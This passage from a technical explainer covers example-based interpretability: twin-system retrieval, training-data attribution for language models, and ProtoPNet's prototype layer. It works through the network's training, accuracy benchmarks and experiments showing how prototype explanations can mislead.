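where *h*ᵢ now means the *i*-th number of a single embedding and *w*ᵢ is its weight for the predicted class. When several layers lie between the features and the output, Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions with DeepLIFT, a method that traces an output back through the network.

The bird with embedding (2, 1, 3) has contributions of (2, 0, 0) to its predicted class. The training woodpecker's contributions are (3, 0, 0), at a distance of 1, and the sparrow's are (0, 2, 0), at a distance of 2.83. Foliage doesn't affect these distances because the head gives it zero weight. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) explain in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* that neighbours found this way tend to have the same predicted class, based on similar features. This answers the objection that neighbours found from embeddings alone reflect the backbone but not the decision.

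Kenny and Keane measured how often the twin's prediction agreed with the network's on test images. Switching from activations to contributions raised agreement on CIFAR-10 from 81% to 99.7%. With features from a much larger pretrained network, agreement rose from 70% to 98%. These results exclude training images that the network misclassified. Including those images lowered agreement but did not noticeably change which methods did best.

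Such high agreement shows that the neighbours match the network's decision, but not that they match its reasons. With the misclassified training images removed, a twin that represented each image only by the network's predicted class would agree with the network every time, even though its neighbours would be arbitrary members of that class. Contributions carry some of the same information, because each image's contributions use the weights of its own predicted class. Whether the neighbours match the network's reasons therefore depends on how accurate the contributions are. They are exact for a single linear head but only estimates with DeepLIFT, and Poché and colleagues point to doubts about whether such attribution methods capture a network's internal process. Kenny and Keane themselves describe the approach as closer to justifying a prediction than to making the network transparent.

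Like part-prototype matches, whole-image neighbours don't show which shared feature made them similar. Kenny and Keane reduce this problem by highlighting the area where the feature with the largest contribution is active. For a handwritten 4, the highlighted area was the gap at the top, which distinguishes it from a 9.

### Costs and near-duplicates

Embeddings take little storage, about 8 gigabytes for a million vectors of 2,048 numbers at four bytes per number. Deep k-NN needs more because early layers can produce tens of thousands of numbers per image. A full gradient has one entry per network weight, so with 25 million weights, the gradients for a million training examples would take 100 terabytes. Using only the head's gradient avoids this, because the embedding and the residual are enough to compute the cosine.

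Comparing the input with every stored vector takes time proportional to the size of the training set. Deep k-NN uses locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar vectors the same code, so the search examines only the vectors with matching codes. For the twin system, Kenny and Keane needed just under two hours on a laptop to compute contributions for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. A new image then took less than 30 seconds, and the search itself less than 0.05 seconds.

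Access to the training data may be a bigger obstacle. A company that licenses a model often cannot see the examples it was trained on. A hospital that can see them may still have no right to show one patient's scan to explain another patient's diagnosis. Removing names is not always enough, because the image itself may identify someone. One option is to search only the examples that people have agreed to share, but the closest match may then be much less similar to the input.

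Even with full access, the top results may be nearly the same picture, such as three frames of one bird taken a second apart. They look like three pieces of evidence but amount to little more than one. Search engines deal with this through maximal marginal relevance, which chooses results one at a time and subtracts a penalty for resembling those already chosen:

score = ½ · similarity to the input − ½ · highest similarity to a chosen example.

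The user can change the two weights, which are both 0.5 in this example. Suppose the first result has a similarity of 0.95 to the input. A near-duplicate has a similarity of 0.94 to the input and 0.99 to the first result, so it scores 0.5 × 0.94 − 0.5 × 0.99 = −0.025. A different photograph, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.60, scores 0.10 and takes second place. ProtoDash would have a similar effect if its target dataset contained only the input. The reranked list no longer shows the true nearest neighbours, so an alternative is to keep the original ranking, group the duplicates and state how many there are.

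### Retrieval for language models

For language models, researchers call the task training data attribution. They look for the training documents that contributed to a passage the model produced. The training text can contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at this scale the methods that need the least computation use the least information about the model.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces model outputs back to trillions of training tokens. It searches a sorted index of the training text for long word-for-word matches, and search time grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The matching doesn't use the model's weights, so the same passage from a different model would match the same documents. It also misses anything reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed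 variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results.

Embeddings can find similar documents that use different words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a model with a small additional network that maps the model's internal vector into the space of an indexed training corpus. A nearest-neighbour search then returns the most similar pieces of training text. The paper states that this doesn't estimate the effect of removing a document, because computing the inverse of *H* is intractable at that scale.

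Researchers can still estimate such effects, but this takes much more computation per document. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used two methods, TrackStar and MAGIC, on a set of 72 documents. TrackStar compares gradients, and the paper ran it on Llama 3.1 8B (eight billion weights). MAGIC works backwards through the entire fine-tuning run to estimate how the loss would change without each document. Its scores depend on the order of the training documents, and a pilot showed that a single run can be misleadingly noisy, so the paper repeated the procedure with five random orders. Software libraries such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) now provide attribution methods for large models.

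The choice of method strongly affects which training examples are retrieved. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. The methods fell into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately within a family and poorly between families, and this pattern held across models. For the same sentence, two families may return plausible lists of sources that share few documents. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the families capture different notions of influence and that a full account may need several of them.

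Researchers have no single standard for judging which list of retrieved examples is better. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) explains that some benchmarks retrain models on random subsets of the data and test whether a method's scores predict the retrained models' outputs. Others test whether a method ranks documents known to support a fact near the top. Retraining results vary by chance, so a method that agrees well with the retrained models may still be no better at finding the supporting documents.

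## ProtoPNet: a classifier that computes its answer from prototypical parts

ProtoPNet learns its prototypes during training, whereas retrieval starts from a trained network. ProtoPNet revises an earlier network that used whole-image prototypes, and many later part-prototype models are based on it.

### Whole-image prototypes and their decoder

The earlier network, from *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector back into an image. For MNIST's handwritten digits, the encoder reduces 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The network also learns 15 prototype vectors of the same length. To classify a digit, it computes the squared distance from the digit's vector to each prototype, takes a weighted sum of these distances for each class using learned weights,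 and picks the class with the highest sum. The decoder can turn the prototypes into images because they have the same format as encoded digits.

Training minimises the classification error, the decoder's reconstruction error and two terms for the prototypes. One is the average squared distance from each prototype to its nearest training example, and the other is the average squared distance from each training example to its nearest prototype. Li and colleagues tried removing these terms when training a network to recognise which of 11 angles a computer-rendered car was shown from. Without the term that pulls prototypes towards examples, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images. When they removed only the term that pulls examples towards prototypes, some prototypes were nearly alike.

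The network lost little accuracy on these simple images. It classified 99.22% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary convolutional network. On the cars it reached 93.5%, compared with 94.2% for the ordinary network, a difference of one image out of 154.

The learned weights are harder to interpret than the prototype pictures suggest. The prototype that looks like an 8 has a weight of −20.45 for the class 8, so a digit far from that prototype gets a much lower score for 8. The network therefore classifies a digit mostly by ruling out the other digits. Another prototype looks like a 2 but has more negative weights for 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) than for 2 (−2.69).

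The decoded pictures can also mislead. All the car prototypes had the same average colour, and Li and colleagues concluded that colour was unimportant to how the network recognised the angle. But a prototype in the middle of a group of differently coloured cars would have an average colour even if colour affected the distances.

Chen and colleagues, whose team shared members with Li's, dropped the decoder because it fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural images. Removing it also made training easier. In ProtoPNet, each prototype is identical to the embedding of a patch in a training photograph, so the patch can be shown as a picture of the prototype.

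### From photograph to score sheet

ProtoPNet starts with a standard backbone and adds two small layers, which process each cell of the backbone's 7 by 7 output grid separately. They output 128, 256 or 512 numbers per cell, each between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues gave each of the 200 bird species ten prototypes, so the network stores 2,000 prototypes, each a vector of this length.

The network compares every prototype with all 49 cells. If *d* is the distance between a prototype and a cell, their similarity is

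score = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε)),

where ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The 49 scores form the prototype's activation map. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, the map becomes a heat map of where the match is strongest. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores (max pooling), so a matching head counts equally wherever it appears in the picture.

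In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 on the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Solving the formula for the squared distance gives

*d*² = (1 − ε · e^score) / (e^score − 1).

With ε = 0.0001, the squared distance is 0.019 to the clay-coloured sparrow prototype and 0.31 to the Brewer's sparrow prototype, so the Brewer's prototype is about four times as far away. The distances hardly depend on ε, which must be below about 0.0015 for the woodpecker's head to score 6.499.

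Because of the logarithm, the score rises much faster as a match becomes nearly exact. Reducing a squared distance from 0.02 to 0.01 adds about 0.68 to the score, whereas reducing it from 0.31 to 0.30 adds only 0.025. One nearly exact match can therefore outweigh several moderate ones. The woodpecker head's score of 6.499, for instance, is higher than the total of four matches scoring 1.447 each.

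For each species, the classification head then multiplies the 2,000 scores by that species' weights and adds the results. The table shows a simplified case with two species and two prototypes each, where each prototype has weight 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. It uses the published scores for the birds' heads and invented distances for their wings.

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Score |
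|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 0.019 | 3.954 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 0.050 | 3.043 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 0.308 | 1.447 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 0.100 | 2.397 |

The clay-coloured sparrow gets a logit of 6.997 and the Brewer's sparrow 3.844. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, would give the clay-coloured sparrow about 96%. The heads account for 2.507 of its 3.153 lead, or roughly four fifths. A user needs the score sheets of both species to see this, because the winner's sheet alone shows two good matches but not that the wings barely distinguish the two birds.

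To show a prototype as a picture, Chen and colleagues run its source photograph through the network and enlarge the activation map. They then cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of the values. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the rectangle covers at least 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50-by-50 square. They take a high similarity score to mean that the two patches contain a similar concept, but later attacks on these scores call that inference into question.

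### Three training stages

Training needs the species label of each photograph but no labels for body parts. In the first stage, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while the head stays fixed. The head gives each prototype a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. If these weights could change, they could compensate for badly placed prototypes. With the weights fixed, a clay-coloured sparrow too close to a Brewer's sparrow prototype gets a lower score for the correct species, so the backbone has to learn to separate the two.

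This stage minimises the usual classification error plus two other terms. The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch in a photograph and any prototype of its own species, averaged over all training photographs. The separation cost is minus the same average for prototypes of other species, so minimising it pushes those prototypes away from the photograph's patches. For the sparrow in the table, the cluster cost is 0.019 and the separation cost is −0.100.

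Both costs depend only on the nearest prototype. For this photograph, the cluster cost doesn't pull on the clay-coloured wing because the head is closer. Neither cost requires a species' ten prototypes to differ from one another, or even requires each one to be the nearest to some photograph, so ghost prototypes can arise. Li and colleagues' network also pulled every example towards its nearest prototype, but regardless of class.

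The separation cost is new in ProtoPNet. It discourages prototypes of features that several species share, such as a red crown found on two kinds of woodpecker. Chen and colleagues want this because such a feature isn't characteristic of either species. The drawback is that users are less likely to learn from the explanation what two similar species have in common.

The second stage is projection. For each prototype, the method searches all the training photographs of its species for the patch with the closest embedding and replaces the prototype with that embedding. A species with 30 training photographs has 30 × 49 = 1,470 patches to search. Projection makes each prototype identical to the embedding of a training patch, so the picture shown to the user comes from the patch used in the computation. Li and colleagues' penalty only kept prototypes near training examples.

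In the third stage, only the head's weights change, while the backbone and prototypes stay fixed. The method minimises the classification error plus a penalty on the absolute weight between each prototype and every species other than its own. The penalty drives most of these weights from −0.5 to nearly zero. This reduces explanations like "this is a Brewer's sparrow because it doesn't look like a clay-coloured one", which was the main form of reasoning in Li and colleagues' digit network. Because only the head changes, the problem is convex, so any minimum the optimiser finds is a global one. Chen and colleagues report that this stage also improves accuracy.

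The three stages can repeat. Further gradient descent moves the prototypes away from their source patches, so they need another projection before they can be shown as pictures.

### When projection leaves a prediction unchanged

Projecting 2,000 prototypes at once could change many predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the network was confident enough before the projection.

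How far a prototype may move depends on *d*, its distance before projection from the nearest patch of the photograph, and on a chosen number δ between 0 and 1. Each prototype of the correct species may move by at most (√(1 + δ) − 1) · *d*, and its *d*² must not exceed 1 − δ. Each prototype of another species may move by at most θ · *d* − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ). With δ = 0.5, the correct species' prototypes may move by up to 22% of *d*, and the others by up to 18% of *d*, less √ε.

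The theorem also assumes that the photograph's nearest patch to each prototype stays the same after the projection. Every species must have the same number of prototypes *m*, and the head's weights must be 1 for a prototype's own species and 0 for all others. Under these conditions, the correct species' logit falls by at most

Δ = *m* · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

and no other logit rises by more than Δ. If the correct species leads by at least 2Δ, the prediction can't change.

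The required lead is very large. For ten prototypes per species and δ = 0.5, it is 16.2, and for any δ it exceeds 20 · log 2, or 13.9. At a lead of 13.9, the network assigns the correct species about a million times the probability of the runner-up. The bound is also loose, because Δ stays above 6.9 even as δ approaches zero and the permitted movement vanishes.

A prototype may move less when it closely matches the image. The clay-coloured head is 0.139 away from the sparrow photograph, so with δ = 0.5 it may move by only 0.031. The theorem also assumes different weights from those used in training, where the weights for other species are still −0.5 at the first projection. It proves that small movements can't change a prediction that has a very large lead, but for ordinary predictions one has to measure accuracy before and after the projection.

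In *This Looks Better than That*, Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) report that projection can lower accuracy early in training, but that this effect subsides later. They therefore measure accuracy on held-out photographs just before and just after each projection, and stop training only when neither measurement has improved over three successive projections.

### Accuracy on birds and cars

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with its black-box counterparts on CUB photographs cropped to the bird. They trained both on the same photographs, including artificially altered copies. VGG, ResNet and DenseNet are families of standard image networks, and the number in each network's name gives its depth. Each accuracy is the average of three runs.

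| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Black-box counterpart | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

The standard deviations are between 0.1 and 0.4 points, so chance differences between runs can't explain most of the gaps. ProtoPNet helps the two weakest backbones and hurts the stronger ones. Besides restricting the black box, ProtoPNet adds two layers and two loss terms, which may help a backbone that separates the species poorly by itself.

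Adding the logits of several ProtoPNets improves accuracy further. A combination of VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 reached 84.8% on cropped photographs. On full photographs, three networks that individually scored 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% reached 80.8% together. The combined model is still a sum of prototype scores, but each species has 30 prototypes instead of ten, so the full explanation is three times as long. Chen and colleagues compare the 84.8% with other models, such as B-CNN at 85.1%. A closer comparison would be with a combination of the three black-box counterparts, which would probably also be more accurate than each one alone.

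On Stanford Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of its black-box counterparts'. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 91.4%, about the same as B-CNN's 91.3%.

### Does the accuracy loss come from the design or the training?

A prototype layer could lower accuracy for several reasons. The head receives only the best match for each prototype, projection restricts the prototypes to patches from the training set, and the penalty in the third stage discourages negative evidence. But a drop in accuracy could also come from poorly chosen hyperparameters, which developers set before training. ProtoPNet has more of these than an ordinary network, including the number of prototypes and the weight of each additional loss term.

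Willard and colleagues, who include two of ProtoPNet's authors, examined this with ProtoPNeXt, a software framework for building and tuning such models. They used Bayesian optimisation, which uses previous runs to predict which settings are worth trying next, and allowed 12 GPU-days for each combination of backbone and model type. The settings included the learning rate, the number of prototypes per species (from 1 to 16), the strengths of the cluster and separation costs, and the number of extra layers.

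They also tried replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The vectors (0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4) point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, the maximum. Their squared distance is 0.2, so ProtoPNet's original formula gives them a modest score of about 1.8.

The table shows accuracy on full CUB photographs. The tuned models differ from the original ProtoPNet only in their hyperparameters and their use of cosine similarity. Willard and colleagues selected these models by their accuracy on a held-out tenth of the training photographs.

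| Backbone | Black-box counterpart | Earlier ProtoPNet | Tuned ProtoPNet with cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| VGG-19 | 71.3% | 72.6% | 74.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0% | 72.4% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.7% | 81.1% | 86.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.2% | 74.0% | 75.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0% | 75.4% | 80.7% |

(The DenseNet and VGG headings in the paper's main accuracy table appear to be swapped, and the figures here follow its other tables.)

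Every backbone improved, by 1.5 to 5.3 points. DenseNet-161 went from 4.6 points below its black-box counterpart to 0.7 above, so using prototypes did not make its earlier deficit unavoidable. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 are still 1.6 and 2.7 points below their black-box counterparts.

These gains are probably understated in one respect. Willard and colleagues point out that earlier work often lacked separate validation photographs and in effect chose the best model by its test accuracy, which makes the published figures somewhat too high. When they select their own models that way, ResNet-50's accuracy rises from 86.4% to 87.0% and DenseNet-121's from 75.5% to 77.6%.

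The comparison with black boxes is less reliable. Willard and colleagues describe tuning only the prototype models, and an ordinary network might also improve with 12 GPU-days of tuning. The ResNet-50 result is especially uncertain because its backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, while the others were pretrained on ImageNet. If the black-box ResNet-50 didn't have the same pretraining, some of the 7.7-point lead comes from the pretraining data.

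Using cosine similarity instead of Euclidean distance seems to matter more than tuning the settings. For all six backbones, cosine models with the first settings tried were more accurate than the best Euclidean models found in the search. Prototypes made of several pieces that can shift relative to one another brought little or no further improvement.

Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, extended the comparison to five architectures. To find out why cosine helps, they also tested normalised Euclidean distance, which scales all vectors to length 1 before measuring the distance. *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026) gives these accuracies for ProtoPNet on full CUB photographs:

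| Backbone | Euclidean | Normalised Euclidean | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 69.2% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| VGG-19 | 69.2% | 67.3% | 73.4% |

Normalisation accounts for most of the improvement with DenseNet-161 and ResNet-50 but for none of it with VGG-19. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 · cosine, so both measures always pick the same patch as the best match for a given prototype. The scores then differ only in how steeply they rise as a match gets closer. The logarithm in ProtoPNet's formula makes its score rise very unevenly, which may hinder training with some backbones.

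The Euclidean models may have been at a disadvantage in this experiment. To save computation, Moffett and colleagues used epochs (passes through the training data) effectively a tenth as long as those of the original ProtoPNet, and they acknowledge in the appendix that the longer schedule probably helped the Euclidean version. Chen and colleagues' Euclidean ProtoPNet scored 75.7% on full photographs with DenseNet-161, well above the 69.2% here. Cosine models clearly train faster and more reliably, but their advantage after long training could be smaller than it is in the table.

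Comparing the other architectures helps to show whether later improvements came from new ideas or from the similarity measure. TesNet encourages the prototypes of a class to be orthogonal, ST-ProtoPNet learns two complementary sets of prototypes, Deformable ProtoPNet uses the shifting pieces mentioned above, and ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. With ResNet-50 and cosine similarity, the original ProtoPNet design and ST-ProtoPNet both reached 86.5%, TesNet 86.2%, Deformable ProtoPNet 86.1% and ProtoTree 82.5%. Switching from Euclidean distance to cosine improved almost every combination of architecture and backbone, although TesNet with ResNet-50 fell from 86.3% to 86.2%. None of the models was fully optimised, so small differences mean little, but these results give no sign that the more complicated designs are better.

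Results on Stanford Cars fit this pattern less well. A tuned cosine ProtoPNet reached 84.5% with DenseNet-161, far below the 92.7% listed for ST-ProtoPNet. The original dataset is no longer available, and the copy used for tuning has known labelling errors, so the data may account for some of the gap.

The evidence suggests that most of the original accuracy loss on CUB came from Euclidean distance and poor hyperparameters. Computing predictions from prototypes may still lower accuracy by a few points with some backbones. Measuring this drop properly would require giving the black-box models the same amount of tuning and the same pretraining.

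### Accuracy and the number of prototypes

Willard and colleagues also tuned their models for accuracy and prototype quality together. Their quality score is the average of three measures, each between 0 and 1. Consistency measures how reliably a prototype matches the same body part. Stability measures how little its match changes when someone adds noise to the photograph. When each prototype covers one cell, sparsity is the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes.

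For ResNet-50, the joint search raised the quality score from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100 and lowered accuracy from 86.4% to 86.2%. Across three backbones and two kinds of prototype, quality rose by 2.8 to 15.9 points, while accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points. Models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore have prototypes of very different quality, as we would expect from Rudin's argument about the Rashomon set. However, the validity of the quality score depends on its three measures, and Willard and colleagues don't claim that these are the right mix.

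Using few prototypes can weaken explanation by parts. Their model with 86.2% accuracy has 253 prototypes for 200 species. If every species has at least one, then at least 147 species have exactly one. The explanation is much shorter than with ten prototypes per species, but for most species it contains only one match to the predicted species, with no separate evidence from the head, wing and belly.

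Projection can reduce the number of distinct prototypes because several prototypes of a species can land on the same training patch and become identical. Among the most accurate tenth of the ProtoPNets that Moffett and colleagues trained on full CUB photographs, 29% to 39% of the initial prototypes remained distinct with cosine similarity, compared with 63% to 82% with Euclidean distance. At the cosine rates, a model that starts with 2,000 prototypes would end up with roughly 580 to 780 distinct ones. This improves the model's sparsity score, but it is also a form of prototype collapse. Published prototype counts usually don't reflect it because they give the initial number.

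## Does the prototype look like the input? Experiments on similarity and location

ProtoPNet's score sheet lists the numbers that produced a prediction, but users see pictures next to those numbers. A score of 3.954 means that two embeddings are close. Users are likely to read it as meaning that the bird in the photograph has the same kind of head as the bird in the prototype. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether users can rely on that reading. They argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if

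two patches look similar to ProtoPNet ⇔ two patches look similar to a person.

They reason that showing a user two patches explains a decision only if the user finds them similar for the same reasons that the model rates them as similar. Otherwise the user would have to interpret the embeddings, which come from an opaque backbone.

Requiring a model to always give similar scores to image parts that look alike to people is too strict. ProtoPNet has to score the heads of a clay-coloured sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow differently even if most people can't tell them apart, and its separation cost trains it to do so. Hoffmann and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing two versions of the same photograph, so a difference in species can't explain a difference in score.

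### Moving a match from the head to the stomach

To find out whether patches with a high score must look alike, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with three backbones on CUB. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then looked for small pixel changes that would maximise

average score at the target cells − average score at the original cells.

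They used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase this difference and cuts back any change beyond a set limit. The limit for each colour value was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people can hardly see. The search took 40 steps and changed only the patches relevant to the two scores.

In one published example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the real head. The model still classified all the altered photographs in these examples correctly. This can happen because max pooling discards the position of a match, so a match on the stomach adds as much to the logit as an equally strong one on the head.

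The pictures show successful attacks, but the paper's appendix gives success rates for 200 randomly chosen, correctly classified test photographs. For each photograph, Hoffmann and colleagues attacked the five best-matching prototypes and counted a success if at least one then scored higher at another patch than at its original one.

| Backbone and training | Attack succeeded | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
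|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 99.5% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 34.0% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-34, standard | 93.0% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 27.0% | 58.8% |

These rates show that the position of a match is easy to change in nearly every photograph. They don't measure how often a match moved somewhere absurd, since any other patch could be the target.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered photographs. It cut the attack's success rate by more than half but lowered accuracy by about 20 points, far more than any difference between ProtoPNet and its black-box counterparts. Hoffmann and colleagues tried only one quick version, for ten epochs, so a better trade-off may be possible.

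The attack shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a resemblance, but ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to move a match, so it gives little evidence of how often scores mislead in normal use. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves write that ProtoPNets usually produce understandable decisions.

### Compressed photographs

JPEG compression is a more realistic problem. It leaves faint artefacts, and a dataset assembled from several sources may contain more of them in some classes than in others. Hoffmann and colleagues imitated this by compressing all the photographs of 100 randomly chosen bird species, out of 200, at 20% quality. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixture and tested each one twice, once with the same species compressed and once with the original photographs.

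| Backbone | Same species compressed | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from the species whose photographs had been compressed. If those species make up half the test set, accuracy on them fell by 63 to 72 points. The networks had evidently learned to treat the artefacts as evidence of species. This helped while the artefacts were present, when accuracy with ResNet-18 was about 4 points higher than for a ProtoPNet trained on the normal data.

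The explanations didn't reveal any of this. For a compressed photograph, the score sheet showed a plausible match between two bird parts. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave the network the clean version, which looks almost the same to a person, the score for the same prototype dropped sharply. The order of the best-matching prototypes also changed, so the scores hadn't all shrunk by the same factor.

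The paper shows these score changes only in selected examples and gives no average drop over the test set. The loss of accuracy is much stronger evidence because it covers all the test photographs. A network that computes its answer only from prototype scores can't lose that much accuracy unless many of the scores change.

The score sheet in this experiment was faithful in the narrow sense that it listed the scores the network added up. But the picture was misleading, because it can lead the user to attribute the match to the bird's markings. Hoffmann and colleagues consider this more dangerous in medical imaging, where people are less able to notice that a match makes no sense.

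They also tried compressing each training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species. Accuracy was 74.6% to 76.6% on the compressed test set and 76.3% to 77.7% on the original one. The prototype scores became much less erratic, but the problem did not disappear. This remedy lowers accuracy far less than adversarial training does, but developers can apply it only if they already suspect compression.

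### Naming the colour, shape or texture behind a match

Before these experiments, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, had proposed adding a short list of reasons to each match. Their method makes five altered copies of a photograph, with changed hue or shape, or with less texture, contrast or saturation. To change the shape, for example, it warps the picture along a sine wave. The importance of a characteristic for one match is

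score with the original photograph − score with the altered photograph,

measured at the same patch. If a match scores 4.0 and falls to 2.5 after a change of hue, hue has an importance of 1.5.

A prototype also gets general importance scores that don't depend on a particular test photograph. These are averages over the training photographs, weighted by how well each one matches the prototype. Suppose changing the hue lowers a similarity score of 4.0 by 1.5 in one photograph and leaves a similarity score of 0.5 unchanged in another, which doesn't contain the part. The plain average of the drop is 0.75, but the weighted average is 1.33, because the photograph without the part has little weight.

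Nauta and colleagues applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 78.3% accuracy on cropped CUB photographs and found several prototypes that users would probably misread. One showed webbed feet, but hue mattered much more than shape. When they checked the best-matching photographs of other species, they found birds with red feet. Another prototype seemed to show a red eye, but it also matched black-eyed birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. Several white pelican prototypes looked much the same to a person but responded to different characteristics.

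The relative sizes of these scores depend on how strongly the method alters each characteristic. Nauta and colleagues adjusted the five alterations so that each moved the training embeddings by the same average distance. This makes the scores comparable in terms of the network's embeddings, but reducing the texture may also affect the shape slightly. They also tested whether the general scores differ between training and test photographs, and took extremely small p-values as confirmation that there is no significant difference. A small p-value normally indicates that there is a significant difference, so these tests don't support their claim that the scores generalise.

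Showing users several of a prototype's best-matching patches, like those Nauta and colleagues examined for the red feet, can help them narrow down its meaning without altering any photographs. One picture of a webbed foot leaves colour and shape equally plausible, but a row of red feet with and without webbing suggests that the prototype represents colour.

Neither remedy would reliably have exposed the compression problem. Compression isn't one of the five characteristics, and the artefacts would be as hard to see in a row of matching patches as in a single patch. Developers could easily add recompression as a sixth alteration, though, and the resulting changes in score could show that compression mattered.

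### Which pixels a match depends on

Even when two patches look alike, the patch on the screen may not be what the network compared. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 activation map to the size of the photograph and draws a box around the highest values. This assumes that the top-left cell of the map, for example, describes only the top-left corner of the photograph.

A cell's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. A convolutional layer combines each position with its neighbours, so the field grows from layer to layer. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated that in most networks used for part-prototype models, the average field at the embedding covers the entire photograph. The smallest average field, in VGG-19, covers about 70% of it. A box covering 5% of the photograph therefore leaves out most of the pixels that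 could have changed the score.

Distant pixels in a large receptive field can influence a cell, but their effect may be small. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured this effect with another attack. For each CUB test photograph, they took the best-matching prototype, drew a box around the top 10% of its activation map, and changed only pixels outside the box to lower the prototype's score. If the score depended only on what the user sees in the box, it would not change.

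They report how much of the score was lost and how far the box moved. The box change is 1 minus the ratio of the area shared by the old and new boxes to the total area they cover. The table gives results for ResNet-34 backbones, including ProtoPool, a model in which species can share prototypes. "Retrained" means the best version with the remedies described below.

| Model | Score lost | Box change | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack |
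|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 1.7% | 8.5% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, retrained | 0.1% | 9.0% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, retrained | 8.4% | 30.0% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, retrained | 1.7% | 20.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |

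Even under attack, ProtoPNet's best match kept about three quarters of its score, so the box isn't arbitrary, but the pixels outside it clearly contribute to the score. On average, 13.5 prototypes of other species overtook the attacked prototype in ProtoPNet, compared with 2.9 in TesNet.

The percentages of lost score are hard to compare between models because the models use different similarity formulas. For vectors of length 1, moving from a squared distance of 0.02 to 0.04 lowers ProtoPNet's logarithmic score by 17% but lowers cosine similarity by only 1%. Some of TesNet's advantage probably comes from this difference, but TesNet also does better on the movement of the box and the number of overtaking prototypes, which depend much less on the scale of the scores. Sacha and colleagues retrained TesNet without its special loss terms and found it about as robust, so they credit its similarity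 function, which projects patches onto the prototypes. This agrees with the finding that cosine similarity accounts for much of the progress in accuracy.

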